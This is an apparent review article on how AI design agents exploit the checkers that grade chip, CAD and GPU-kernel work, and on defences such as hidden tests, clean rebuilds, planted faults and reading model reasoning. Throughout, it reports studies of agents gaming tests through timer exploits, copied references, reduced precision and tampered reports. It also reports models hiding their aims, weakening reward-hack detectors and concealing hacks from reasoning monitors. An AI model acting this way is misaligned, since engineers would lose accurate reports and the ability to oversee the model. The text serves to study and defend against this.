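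Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, rebuilt the method and found that the proxy cost correlated poorly with the final measures of quality from the full layout tools. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) objected in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the rebuilt version had no pre-training and far less computing power than the original. They also argued that the critics' own data showed a weak positive correlation between the proxy cost and nearly all the final measures, and that the comparison had left out placements with a high proxy cost.

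Leaving out the high-cost placements lowers the correlation, but it may also make the comparison more relevant, because a trained model mostly produces placements with a low proxy cost. The proxy could easily separate terrible placements from decent ones and still give little guidance about which decent one is best. The dispute is also more about efficiency than safety. Google has used the method in several generations of its own AI chips, and those layouts still had to pass the final checks.

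A design chosen for having the best estimate will, on average, turn out worse than estimated, even if nobody exploits the checker. Suppose that ten candidate designs are late by 0.15 nanoseconds on average. Their true timing varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 nanoseconds, and the early-stage estimate adds an error with the same standard deviation. The candidate with the best estimate will appear to be about 0.07 nanoseconds early, but on average it will be about 0.04 nanoseconds late, because half of its apparent advantage over the average candidate comes from estimation error.

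*TicTacBench* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well early timing estimates predict the final result. (This Wang group is different from the one that trained VeriReason.) Each of the 30 tasks gives an agent a circuit that misses its timing target, and the agent has to rewrite the RTL to meet it. The agent can run a limited number of timing analyses before layout, but the grade comes from an analysis after layout, when the wire positions are known.

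Designs that appeared to meet their timing in the early analysis, before layout, often failed after layout. The agent that looked best in the early analysis also wasn't the best after layout. By the final measure, the best agent, running GPT-5.4, met the target in 53.3% of tasks, and no agent met it in 23% of them. Part of the problem was that agents stopped too soon. On a 64-bit adder, failed runs tried several similar versions and settled on the ordinary plus operator because it looked best in the early analysis, while a successful run restructured the adder.

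The agents also made the circuits larger as they made them faster, and the target didn't cover area. Wang, Fang and colleagues multiplied area by delay for each design, and by this measure every agent made the circuits worse on average, by between 2.5% and 11.9%. That may be a reasonable trade when timing is the goal, but it is a simple example of how optimising for a score can worsen something the score doesn't measure.

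### What training runs have shown

Researchers have published little about reward hacking in the training of hardware-design models. The Verilog projects described earlier report higher benchmark scores and smaller circuits, but no one seems to have published how often an RTL model in training earned its reward with a broken design. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* points out that existing benchmarks for RTL agents generally cannot detect such behaviour. The absence of reports is therefore weak evidence that reward hacking is rare.

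Mechanical design has better data because researchers there have compared several measures of the same shape. *DrawScore* (2026), which scores 3D models against engineering drawings, includes an experiment that rewarded validity alone. After 200 training steps, the share of generated models that were valid solids had risen to 86.9%, but their surfaces matched the target shapes less well than before training. Another 200 steps with the drawing-based score improved every geometric measure relative to step 200. *ConCAD* (2026), which presents a system that turns images into CAD programs, notes that a model can drift towards trivial shapes such as a cube if its programs only have to run, which probably explains the poorer match.

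*CADENA* (2026), a system that rebuilds CAD programs from finished shapes, provides the clearest comparison. Its experiment started two training runs from the same model. One rewarded the overlap between the generated and the target solid, and the other rewarded a different geometry score called GMS. On the hardest of three test sets, the results were:

| Model | Overlap (higher is better) | GMS (higher is better) | Surface distance (lower is better) |
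|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.803 | 0.686 | 0.149 |
| Trained on overlap | 0.875 | 0.703 | 0.122 |
| Trained on GMS | 0.759 | 0.729 | 0.304 |

Training on GMS gave the best GMS but the worst shapes, with twice the surface distance of the starting model. Training on overlap improved all three measures. So a narrow reward doesn't always lead to bad designs, and the only way to tell whether it had was to measure something the training hadn't rewarded.

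Rewarding a model for proving its programs correct can still reward the wrong programs if the specification is weak. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model trained to write programs in Dafny, a language whose tools prove that a program meets its specification. In one task, the specification contained a helper function that computed the required answer, and the model could earn the full reward by calling it. In other cases, the specification was too loose to require the intended algorithm. The proofs were valid in all these cases. A model that writes RTL could have the same problem if it is trained with assertions written by another AI.

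The most detailed reports come from GPU kernels, small programs that do heavy calculations on graphics chips. Kernels are software, but their reward has the same form as the one for efficient circuits, since the output has to be correct and a faster program gets a higher reward. In the first training runs for *CUDA-L1* (2025), 82 of 250 generated programs (32.8%) exploited a flaw in the timing. They put work in a separate queue that the timer didn't wait for, which produced an apparent 18-fold speedup. The flaw was discovered only after training had produced programs that exploited it.

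*Kevin* (2025), another project on GPU kernels, reports that small models copied the reference program instead of writing a faster one. It explains that the copies were probably the only programs that earned a reward, so training reinforced them strongly, as in the previous section's example of the four counters. A more capable model did better but still took a shortcut on the harder tasks. It rewrote the easy operations and left the computationally heavy ones, which the tasks were meant to target, to the existing library.

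Stronger models haven't ended the problem. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six types of hack, including a kernel that copies its input and one that runs but whose result nothing uses. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for the same kind of program, 589 submissions by agents (14.5%) contained an exploit:

| Exploit | Share of all submissions | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precision than the task requires | 6.4% | Gap in the rules |
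| Replacing the functions that measure time | 3.3% | Interference with the checker |
| Hiding work in a queue that the timer ignores | 2.5% | Gap in the rules |
| Saving correct results and replaying them in the timed run | 1.6% | Gap in the rules |

Lower precision is the closest parallel to a circuit with missing logic. The program does less work than the specification requires, and the difference in its output is too small for the correctness test to detect.

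### How often software agents exploit their tests

Coding agents provide indirect evidence about design agents, which use many of the same models and also work with files, scripts and test reports. The measured rates range from zero to over 90%, depending mostly on the setting.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models realistic tasks that had an honest solution and some shortcuts. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. One agent, asked to train and evaluate a small model, read the script that would check its submission, saw that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with made-up results. A design agent could do the same with a signoff script that checks for a report but doesn't rerun the analysis.

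DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 are the most relevant comparison for training because they share the same base model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly from that base and V3 mainly on examples, and V3's rate was only 0.6%. All of their later training differs, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of the gap. Rates also rose on harder versions of the tasks for every model, including the two Claude models, which went from 0% to 1.8% and 1.2%. Those two increases are too small to be reliable individually, but the overall pattern clearly shows that an agent is more likely to take a shortcut when solving the task honestly takes longer.

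*ImpossibleBench*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, uses tasks whose tests contradict their descriptions, so any pass means the agent ignored the description. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set based on repairs to large software projects, but only 2.9% of a set of short programming problems. On another set of short problems, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and report a faulty test.

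Few real tasks are impossible, so these figures don't predict how often agents cheat in normal work. They do apply when the testbench and the specification disagree, a situation hardware teams know well. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found the same split. Three commercial coding agents wrote test answers directly into their programs in 0% to 2.1% of clear problems, but did so 22% to 44% of the time on nine problems where the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the description.

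Those experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models on 26 long engineering tasks, with eight attempts per model at each task. Five of the tasks involve physical design: three in CAD, one on sizing concrete buildings and one on designing an electric aircraft. Agents deliberately tried to exploit the grading in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%). Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, 5.3%. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score, because the grader ran separately on its own clean files.

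Ordinary overfitting caused a much larger loss. The agents could test their work on some example cases, and the grader then used hidden ones. Out of 100, scores averaged 18 points higher on the examples than on the hidden cases, and 13 points higher in physical engineering. The overall gap is 12 points if two tasks are excluded because their hidden cases come from a different setting by design. When asked to forecast their hidden scores, the agents overestimated them by 21 points on average.

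One of the CAD tasks asks for a program that turns engineering drawings into solid parts. Gemini 4 Argon's best attempt rebuilt two of the example parts perfectly. On hidden parts of the same kinds, it scored 0.14 out of 1 for a flange and 0.00 for a bracket. For this task and a similar one that starts from 3D scans, GPT-6.1 Sol's programs compared each solid they built with the drawing or scan and used the result to choose or correct the final version. When Cole and colleagues disabled this comparison, the average score over the two tasks fell by 0.47 on the examples and by 0.26 on the hidden parts. The agent's own check therefore improved the scores, but only a little over half of the gain carried over to new parts.

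The gap was small on the concrete buildings, where the examples resemble the hidden cases and scores on the two differed by at most 3.1 points. Example scores also helped in choosing between attempts: picking the attempt with the best example score gained about half as much as picking with knowledge of the hidden results. This selection worked worst on the tasks where the examples overstated performance most, which is where a team would most need it.

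The 1.3% and the 18 points measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. Still, a search for cheating would have found almost nothing in the runs that lost those points. An agent that adjusts a design until the available tests pass is doing what engineers ask, and it uses gaps in the rules without breaking any.

### Does reward hacking spread to other behaviour?

A model that learns to cheat a checker may also behave worse elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment on this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, such as ending the program early with a success signal. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to these tricks.

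The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. In about half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned privately about hiding its real aims. When asked to write code to detect reward hacking, it tried to weaken that code in 12% of cases. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but some of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

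Thaman cites a similar result from Taylor and colleagues (2025), who trained models on examples of harmless cheating and found that the models cheated in new settings and sometimes gave unrelated harmful responses. Both this experiment and Anthropic's made cheating much more likely than normal by describing or demonstrating the tricks, and Anthropic also chose tasks where the tricks would work. The experiments show that the effect can happen but don't measure how often it happens in normal training.

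In one of Anthropic's experiments, when the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The harm seems to depend on what the model has learned to associate with the cheating, and not only on the reward. If so, the three routes may have different effects. A model that edits a DRC report is doing something its training text describes as dishonest, whereas a model rewarded for writing a seven-bit counter may have learned only a bad way to write counters. No published experiment seems to have tested this with rewards from design checkers.

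## How can a checker be made harder to exploit?

An undeserved pass can come from a gap in the rules, from changed test conditions or from interference with the checker. No single defence blocks all three. In *CLOSER-Bench*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine several defences in one protocol for testing AI agents that take a chip from specification to layout. They have built the tools and run ten pilot tasks, but not the full evaluation. The main test design, a circuit that filters a stream of data, had only reached the wiring stage when they wrote the paper. Nobody has yet shown how well the protocol withstands an agent that tries to beat it.

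### Seven gates and one score

The evaluator puts each finished chip through seven gates. A gate has the value 1 if the design passes and 0 if it fails.

| Gate | Question |
|---|---|
| Functional simulation | Does the RTL give the right outputs in the tests? |
| Equivalence checking | Do the synthesized gates compute what the RTL describes? |
| Gate-level simulation | Do the gates also give the right outputs in the tests? |
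| Static timing analysis | Do signals arrive on time? |
| Routing | Did the tools wire the chip successfully? |
| DRC | Does the layout follow the factory's geometric rules? |
| LVS | Does the layout contain the circuit in the netlist? |

The evaluator multiplies the seven values to get G, so one failure makes G zero. It then calculates the score R:

R = G × exp(−Σ wⱼ × ℓⱼ), where ℓⱼ = max(0, log(mⱼ / mⱼ*))

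Here mⱼ is a measured quantity such as area or delay, mⱼ* is its target and wⱼ is its weight. Suppose a chip passes every gate and meets every target except area, which is 20% too large and has a weight of 0.5. Its score is 1.2 to the power −0.5, or 0.91. If the same chip fails LVS, its score is 0.

An average of the gates would still give a chip with one failed check 6/7, or 0.86, and an agent might accept that loss in exchange for a smaller area. Multiplying the gates prevents this trade. The formula also stops rewarding savings once a design meets its targets, whereas the reward in *Alpha-RTL* keeps growing as the circuit shrinks. *GateTruth* similarly gives no extra credit beyond 1.5 times the reference's efficiency. A limit removes some of the incentive to leave out logic, but it also hides real differences between designs. In one *CLOSER-Bench* pilot task, a processor needed a clock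 speed of 120 MHz for full marks, and an agent that reached 181.7 MHz got no extra credit.

With a strict product, a false alarm at any one gate reduces a working design's score to zero. If each of the seven gates wrongly rejects 2% of working designs, independently of the others, about 13% of working designs score zero. In training, the product would also give zero to most early attempts, leaving a model little to learn from.

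Some faults can be caught by only a few of the seven checks. The broken seven-bit counter that gets through its testbench, for example, can pass all of them. Its logic gates match its RTL, its layout matches those gates, and its signals arrive on time. Only the two simulations compare it with what a counter should do, and both use tests that miss the fault.

### Hidden conditions and clean rebuilds

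In *CLOSER-Bench*, the agent can run a public set of tests while it works, but the evaluator grades the result under different conditions. The evaluator changes the width of the data connection, the length of data bursts, the pauses that the receiving side imposes, the input values, the manufacturing and temperature conditions, and the starting arrangement of the layout. A design that fits only the public tests is therefore likely to fail.

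Zhou and colleagues concluded from the pilot that hidden tests need new conditions, not just new random numbers. For example, a testbench that resets the seven-bit counter every few cycles would miss the fault again even with new random inputs, but a hidden test that lets the counter run for 256 cycles would find it.

Hidden test conditions narrow the gaps in the rules, but somebody has to write a second set of tests, and the agent can't learn from the hidden tests' error messages. In PCBSchemaGen, specific error messages raised the pass rate. The tests also stay hidden only if the agent gets few attempts, because an agent that can resubmit freely and see each verdict will gradually fit its design to them. The design can still contain faults that neither set of tests triggers.

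Two further defences guard against interference. The evaluator keeps a list of locked files, including the testbenches, reference models, tool scripts and ready-built programs. It then rebuilds the chip from the agent's edited source files, using clean copies of the scripts. Changing the transistor models or writing its own timing report would therefore not affect an agent's grade. This follows Liu and colleagues' general point about design flows that success on the producer's side doesn't establish that the next stage can accept the work.

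A clean rebuild takes computing time. On a machine with 96 processor cores, the pilot's open-source tools needed 18.3 minutes to lay out a small processor of 27,590 cells. That is acceptable for one final submission, but ChipSeek's training scored about 68,000 designs, which would take the same machine more than two years at that rate. Rebuilding also doesn't fix gaps in the rules, so a broken design that exploits one passes again.

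The evaluator can't lock the timing constraints in the same way, because agents are allowed to edit them in all three of *CLOSER-Bench*'s task types. Timing software ignores unconstrained paths, so an agent could remove a late signal from the report by deleting the line that constrains it. The evaluator therefore searches for unconstrained paths, which is easy because timing tools can already list them. But this search catches only missing constraints. An agent could still write a constraint that gives a signal two clock cycles to arrive when the circuit needs it after one. To find that error, an engineer has to compare the constraints with the specification.

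### Planting known faults

The most direct way to measure a checker is mutation testing, which has four steps:

1. Run the checker on a correct design and confirm that it passes.
2. Make many copies of the design and plant one small fault in each, such as a reversed comparison or a missing reset.
3. Discard the copies that don't compile, since even an empty testbench would appear to reject them.
4. Run the checker on the remaining copies and calculate the share that it rejects.

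The first step matters because a checker that rejects everything would find every planted fault.

*GateTruth* applied this method to RTLLM v2.0, the benchmark that several of the training studies used to measure their gains. It could test 46 of the 50 designs. For 72% of them, the benchmark's testbench caught fewer than 95% of the planted faults. Three testbenches caught none, and two of those missed a fault that inverted every value of a main output. Another design's reference solution failed its own testbench. Some passes that the training studies counted may therefore be false, although the audit doesn't measure how many.

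*VeriBugBench* (2026) describes a testbench for a memory block that ran many tests but checked very little. It wrote a value to address zero and read it back, 100 times. A memory that ignored the address and kept a single value would have passed. A language model helped extend the testbench to cover a range of addresses and data patterns, simultaneous reads and writes, and resets. Across the benchmark's projects, such extensions exposed more planted faults on average, but the gain varied.

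Fault planting can overstate how well a checker works if some faults are wrongly excluded. *GateTruth* first reported that all 60 testbenches in its own set of tasks caught at least 95% of the faults. It had excluded 72 faults by hand because they supposedly didn't change the circuit's behaviour. The testbenches caught 36 of these faults in a later run, so at least half of the exclusions were wrong. Without the exclusions, only 49 testbenches reached 95%. Counting only the faults that simulation caught, as the method required, lowered the number to 46.

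The same audit found that the program could report a perfect result without running any tests. If the hidden test files were missing, every faulty copy failed for that reason, and the program counted each failure as a fault caught. It had skipped the first step, testing the correct design, which would have failed too.

Planting faults shows where the rules have gaps, so that engineers can close them before an AI system finds them. Each fault needs one test run, which takes little computing time for a small block. *GateTruth* used 1,149 faults for its 60 tasks. The method also needs a correct design to plant the faults in, which is harder to get. NVIDIA withholds the reference solutions for CVDP to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't measure its testbenches this way. A team with a new product has no reference until it has built something it trusts. Planted faults are also mostly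 small edits, whereas a real mistake may be a misunderstanding that affects the whole design. *EDA Bench* partly avoids this limit by using control boards that lack their essential circuitry.

### When AI writes the testbench

A *CLOSER-Bench* pilot compared repairing a circuit with testing it, using a converter that links a 64-bit data connection to a 128-bit one. In the first task, an agent had to repair two faults in the converter. In the second, it had to write a testbench, which the evaluator then ran on the correct converter and on 17 versions with hidden faults.

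| Agent and model | Successful repairs | Result of its testbench |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 | 2 of 2 | Found 17 of 17 faults |
| OpenCode, Big-Pickle | 2 of 2 | Found 1 of 17 faults |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4 | 2 of 2 | Rejected the correct converter |

Codex finished its testbench in 10.6 minutes, and the other two agents worked for almost half an hour. Each agent wrote only one testbench, so the results can't rank the models. Even a testbench that caught all 17 planted faults could have a true catch rate as low as 84% (the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval) if those faults were a random sample of all possible ones.

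The pilot shows that an agent can repair a circuit reliably and still write a nearly useless test for it. If a team let Big-Pickle's agent write both the design and the testbench, the testbench would accept 16 of the 17 faulty converters, and a test of the agent's design skills would not have warned the team. Before relying on an AI-written testbench, a team should measure how many planted faults it catches, and the agent that wrote it should not see those faults in advance.

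A second problem arises when one model writes both the design and the testbench. If it misreads the specification, it will probably put the same mistake into both, and the testbench will accept the wrong design. Suppose the model misreads the specification in 10% of tasks. If a different model wrote the testbench and independently misread 10% of specifications, both would be wrong in only 1% of tasks. The design and the testbench would disagree in the 18% of tasks where exactly one model is wrong, and an engineer would have to decide which one. Real models' mistakes will overlap more than this, because an ambiguous sentence can mislead both. Using a separate model for the testbench still catches some wrong designs that would otherwise pass, but it leaves engineers with more disagreements to settle.

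Planted faults can also guide a model as it writes assertions. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes assertions, a program plants faults in the design, and a formal tool checks whether the assertions detect them. The program sends the undetected faults back to the model, which strengthens its assertions. Good sets of assertions eventually caught 90% to 100% of the faults.

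That figure may overstate how well the assertions would do on other faults, because the model has seen the faults they missed. *GateTruth* had this problem with its own testbenches, which AI coding assistants had largely drafted and its author had reviewed. Ten of them fell short of the 95% requirement, with a median of 77.5%, and the author revised them specifically to meet it. Part of the revision excluded faults instead of improving the tests, and under the corrected count seven of the ten still fall short. A team that uses planted faults as feedback therefore needs a second, unseen set of faults, preferably of different kinds, to measure the result.

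### AI-written design rules

AI systems can also write the rules for physical checks. *DRC-Coder* (2024), an early example, uses two language-model agents. One interprets a rule from the factory's documents, and the other turns it into code. They run the code on sample layouts and revise it until its reports match those of a commercial DRC tool.

This method has a good reference only for rules that the commercial tool already covers, and a match shows agreement only on the sample layouts. If no sample contains a diagonal wire, the new code could measure diagonal wires wrongly and still match. Engineers can plant faults here too, by drawing layouts just inside and just outside each limit. For IHP's minimum wire width of 0.16 micrometres, the code should accept a wire of exactly that width and reject one of 0.155 micrometres, whether the wire is straight, bent or diagonal. Once the rules pass,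 they belong with the locked files, because an agent that can edit both the layout and the rules could remove a violation by rewriting the rule.

### Faults in the tools

A checker also depends on software that may itself have bugs. In *GI-RTL-Fuzz*, Zheng, Qu and Lyu (2026) had GPT-4 generate 1,000 hardware designs with unusual combinations of language features. They ran the designs in three simulators (the open-source Verilator and Icarus Verilog, and the commercial ModelSim) and compared the results. They found 11 bugs in Verilator, three in Icarus Verilog and two in ModelSim, and 15 of the 16 were new. In most cases, the simulator accepted illegal code, or reported an error too late or not at all. Three of the Verilator bugs produced wrong results without a warning.

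One of the three affects code as simple as this:

```verilog
result = a + accum;
accum = b;
```

The language standard requires the simulator to run these lines in order, so `result` should use the old value of `accum`. If `a` is 3, `accum` is 5 and `b` is 10, `result` should be 8, but Verilator used the new value and got 13. A model trained on Verilator's verdicts could learn to write code that works only with this error. *CLOSER-Bench* also uses Verilator, though its gate-level simulation and equivalence check give it some protection.

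Running a design in a second simulator exposes bugs that only one of the two simulators has. This requires an extra run, and engineers have to investigate the disagreements. In their most productive setting, Zheng and colleagues found that 41 of the 806 designs that compiled gave different outputs in different simulators. Many of the differences were not bugs. The standard sometimes leaves the order of simultaneous events open, so two simulators can give different results and both be correct. Zheng and colleagues deliberately used rare features in these designs, so ordinary designs should cause fewer disagreements.

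Two tools can also miss the same problem. If two blocks of code write different values to one variable at the same clock tick, the result depends on which block the simulator runs last. None of the three simulators warned about this. If they all ran the blocks in the same order, comparing their results would show no difference, but the manufactured chip could behave differently. A second simulator also doesn't help with a weak testbench, because both would run the same inadequate tests.

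The second tool does not have to be another simulator. For example, Yoshioka's supervising agent recalculated the converter's accuracy from the raw waveforms, so it did not have to rely on the design agents' reports.

### An audit for gamed passes

A team can also search accepted designs for signs of cheating. Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?* for Phoenix-bench, a benchmark of 511 real problems from public hardware projects. (This National University of Singapore group is separate from the one behind PCBSchemaGen.) They kept the checker and its scripts outside the folder that the agents could edit. They then searched 749 successful repairs by four commercial agents for edits to the checker, outputs copied from the tests, deleted assertions and empty repairs.

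The search found no confirmed case among 749 repairs, which puts the true rate below 0.40% at 95% confidence if the search detects every case of the kinds it looked for. On all 511 tasks, the checker also rejected an empty repair and accepted the original developer's repair.

The result is some reassurance that agents didn't interfere with the tests, but weaker evidence that they didn't exploit gaps in the rules. A repair that satisfies the tests without fixing the underlying problem shows none of the four signs, and Zou and colleagues state that the audit doesn't rule out every form of gaming. The audit also appears to cover only the runs where agents got no test results, since its 749 repairs match the number of successes in those runs. In a separate experiment, agents could read the failed test's log, which may contain the expected values, and revise their repair once. Claude Code's success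 rate rose from 38.6% to 84.0%. Much of that gain is probably real, since the logs also identify the faulty line, but agents also had more opportunity to fit their repairs to the tests.

### Keeping a check out of the reward

If a model trains on every available check, a team can't tell whether the model's designs improved or only its scores did. The team can avoid this by keeping at least one strong check out of training and using it only for measurement, as *CADENA*'s experiment did with surface distance.

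A held-out check detects gaps in the rules that training has exploited, though it doesn't prevent the exploitation by itself. *CLOSER-Bench* plans to report the difference between public and hidden scores for this reason. The best candidates are checks that take too long to run on every attempt, such as simulation after parasitic extraction or a full equivalence proof. They need to be run only on a sample of designs. If a team checks 300 randomly chosen designs that earned the reward and finds no fault, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such designs have a fault the check can detect.

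Holding a check out of training means the model can't learn from it, even though it may be the best check available. Shi and Gao did the opposite, training with proofs and measuring with testbenches.

A held-out check also becomes less reliable the more a team uses it to choose or adjust models. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a model and checks 100 accepted designs from each, and 5% of each version's accepted designs are broken. The chance that at least one version's sample contains no more than one broken design is about 53%. If the team picks that version and reports its result, the model will look much more reliable than it is. A fresh sample from the chosen version would correct the estimate. If the team keeps changing the reward until the held-out results improve, it also needs a new check, because the old one has become part of the optimisation.

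### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an engineer or a second model can search that text for plans to cheat. This helps most against interference and changed test conditions, since an agent usually has to plan them. The search can also reveal deliberate use of a gap in the rules, but not accidental use. For example, if a model mistakenly treats seven bits as enough for the counter, its reasoning will contain no plan to cheat.

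Searching a model's written reasoning takes relatively few resources, but training must then neither reward nor penalize that reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The penalty reduced how often the model mentioned shortcuts more than how often it took them.

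Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that was not part of any released model. During the run, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while the number of openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%.

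In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty on reasoning probably caused the silence. Google cites this result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. For a team training a design model, this means using suspicious reasoning to find and fix the flaw in the checker instead of subtracting points for it.

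The method has limits even when training leaves the text alone. In the Google run, the model already hid about one hack in nine at the start. Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning, and Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini models are generally better at this than OpenAI's. Future models may do more of their reasoning without words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports, from before the release of OpenAI's Astra model, that it would use a technique called recurrent depth that works outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. An engineer who reads only the written steps could miss whatever the model works out that way.

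## Can a checker decide which designs get built?

A checker reports violations, and people decide what to do about them. People also choose the rules, accept some violations as harmless and take responsibility for releasing the design. AI systems can now produce designs faster than engineers can read them, so companies have a reason to let a passing check replace some of those decisions.

### Rules, waivers and signatures

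The people who write the rules for a gate are not always the ones who may overrule it.

| Gate | Who writes the rules | Who can accept a violation |
|---|---|---|
| ERC on a circuit board | The software's maker, with changes by the design team | The design team |
| DRC on a circuit board | The design team, from the board manufacturer's limits | The design team, though the manufacturer may refuse the files |
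| DRC on a chip | The foundry | The foundry, at the design team's request |
| Static timing analysis | The design team, through its constraints | The design team |
| Building code check | A public authority | That authority |

A waiver is a recorded decision to accept a violation. Waivers are normal in chip design because some rules are stricter than a particular shape needs. For example, foundries let their densest memory cells break spacing rules that apply elsewhere, because they have made and measured those exact cells. A sound waiver covers one violation in one place and records the reason, the design version and the person who accepted the risk.

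Broad waivers can hide real faults, as KiCad's power flag does. A waiver can also go out of date when somebody changes the design around it.

Timing analysis has a similar mechanism. Engineers can declare a route through the logic a false path, meaning its delay never matters in operation, and the software then ignores it. Liu and colleagues report that LLM4SDC, an AI system that writes timing constraints, produced valid syntax for nearly all of them, but its accuracy on false paths was only 0.67. If an AI system wrongly declares a false path, the timing report omits any late signal on that path and the design looks better than it is. An agent with permission to write waivers or timing exceptions can therefore clear a report without fixing the design, so only a person should have that permission.

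A person gives the design final approval. At a chip company, the leads for logic, verification and layout typically each approve their part before the files go to the foundry. Many countries require a licensed engineer to sign structural drawings and hold that engineer responsible for them. For a small circuit board, one engineer may write the checker's rules, waive violations and order the board.

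### The evidence that travels with a design

A pass applies only to the files and settings that the checker tested. If an engineer changes the clock constraint after the timing run, the old report no longer describes the design. Liu and colleagues argue that each handoff between stages should include the design along with its constraints, check results, version numbers and a record of what produced it. The receiving tool or engineer can then tell whether the results apply to the delivered files.

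Current AI systems rarely provide all of this. Of the 115 systems in the survey, 63 start from something people wrote, usually a specification in ordinary language. Fifty-two of those 63 deliver checker results with their output, but only six deliver a record such as an execution log or a note of human review. Only two receive an independent reference, such as a trusted model of the design, so most check a design without any separate statement of what it should do.

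Sometimes an AI model writes the missing tests, but these are often wrong. In results that Liu and colleagues collected, 33% of the testbenches GPT-4o wrote directly were good. CorrectBench, a system that tests and corrects its own testbenches, raised this to 70%, so 30% were still not good enough to decide which designs get built.

The survey does not settle who has authority over these decisions. Liu and colleagues call for studies that specify who may override a tool's result, accept a remaining risk or authorise an irreversible step. They also distinguish approving an exception from signing off the whole design, two decisions that a single "approve" button would combine.

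### Design agents from the big software companies

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the leading makers of chip design software, all sell or are preparing AI agents that operate their tools. All three keep their established checkers as part of the process. Downing (2026) writes in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that the new agents "all answer to older tools".

Siemens (2026) markets its workflows as "self-verifying" and promises more trustworthy results because physics-based software validates them. Hertz (2026) explains in *Siemens Upgrades Its AI Agent to Enable Self-Verifying Agentic AI EDA Workflows* that the company's Fuse agent sends its decisions through conventional design engines, which check each step before the next one starts. If the agent proposes a timing fix, for example, a timing engine calculates whether it works. Digital Engineering 24/7 reports that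 Fuse also analyses and resolves DRC violations through Calibre, Siemens' widely used layout checker.

Synopsys has announced an agent that handles all verification of a chip's logic, from the test plan to debugging. Synopsys (2026) claims the agent reaches validated RTL "up to 50X" faster, with 20% more coverage. A footnote describes the baseline only as traditional workflows without the company's agents. The announcement doesn't identify the test designs or give the starting coverage. If coverage started at 75%, it could have risen to 90% or 95%, depending on whether the 20% is relative or in percentage points.

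Customers were still evaluating the system in July. In September, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reported that Synopsys planned to make Autopilot, a platform with seven specialised agents, generally available by the end of the year.

Cadence's ChipStack does similar work. According to company material that Liu and colleagues summarise, it writes RTL and testbenches, manages repeated test runs, and debugs and repairs the code. Cadence's AgentStack coordinates agents that work on layout and analog design.

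None of the three companies seems to have published how many faults get past its agents and checkers together. That figure matters more than speed or coverage when deciding which designs get built, since a testbench can reach full coverage without comparing any outputs. Conventional engines do make some checks independent of the agents. For example, a timing engine calculates delays without relying on a language model's judgement. But where an agent writes the test plan as well as the design, a misread specification can end up in both the design and its tests.

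### DRCY, an AI reviewer for circuit boards

DRCY reviews schematics for faults that an electrical rules check (ERC) misses because ERC doesn't account for what the parts are for. Suppose a voltage regulator holds its feedback pin at 0.6 volts, and two resistors set the output to 0.6 × (1 + R1/R2). If R1 is 20,000 ohms and R2 is 10,000 ohms, the output is 1.8 volts. If R1 is 30,000 ohms by mistake, the output is 2.4 volts, but ERC still finds every pin connected. AllSpice's *Using AI in schematic design reviews* describes DRCY catching a fault of this kind on a regulator labelled 1.8 volts.

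Dumont and colleagues describe how the system works:

1. AllSpice's platform converts the schematic into a list of components, pins and nets.
2. An agent sorts each page's components into working groups, such as a regulator with its resistors and capacitors.
3. Other agents find the datasheets and extract pin functions, limits and recommended circuits. One of them scores each extraction, and the system tries up to five sources for a part if the scores are too low.
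4. Several copies of a review agent compare each group with its datasheets in parallel.
5. Another agent merges the reviews. It gives more weight to findings that several copies share and re-examines the others.
6. A last agent groups faults with a common cause, and the system posts them as comments on the schematic.

Checking a typical ten-page schematic takes less than 20 minutes. Dumont and colleagues report regular use at several Fortune 500 companies, an autonomous vehicle company and a space company, but don't name them. They report no test set, catch rate or false alarm rate. Their proposed demonstration, on a board with deliberately inserted errors, would show what the system does but couldn't measure how reliable it is.

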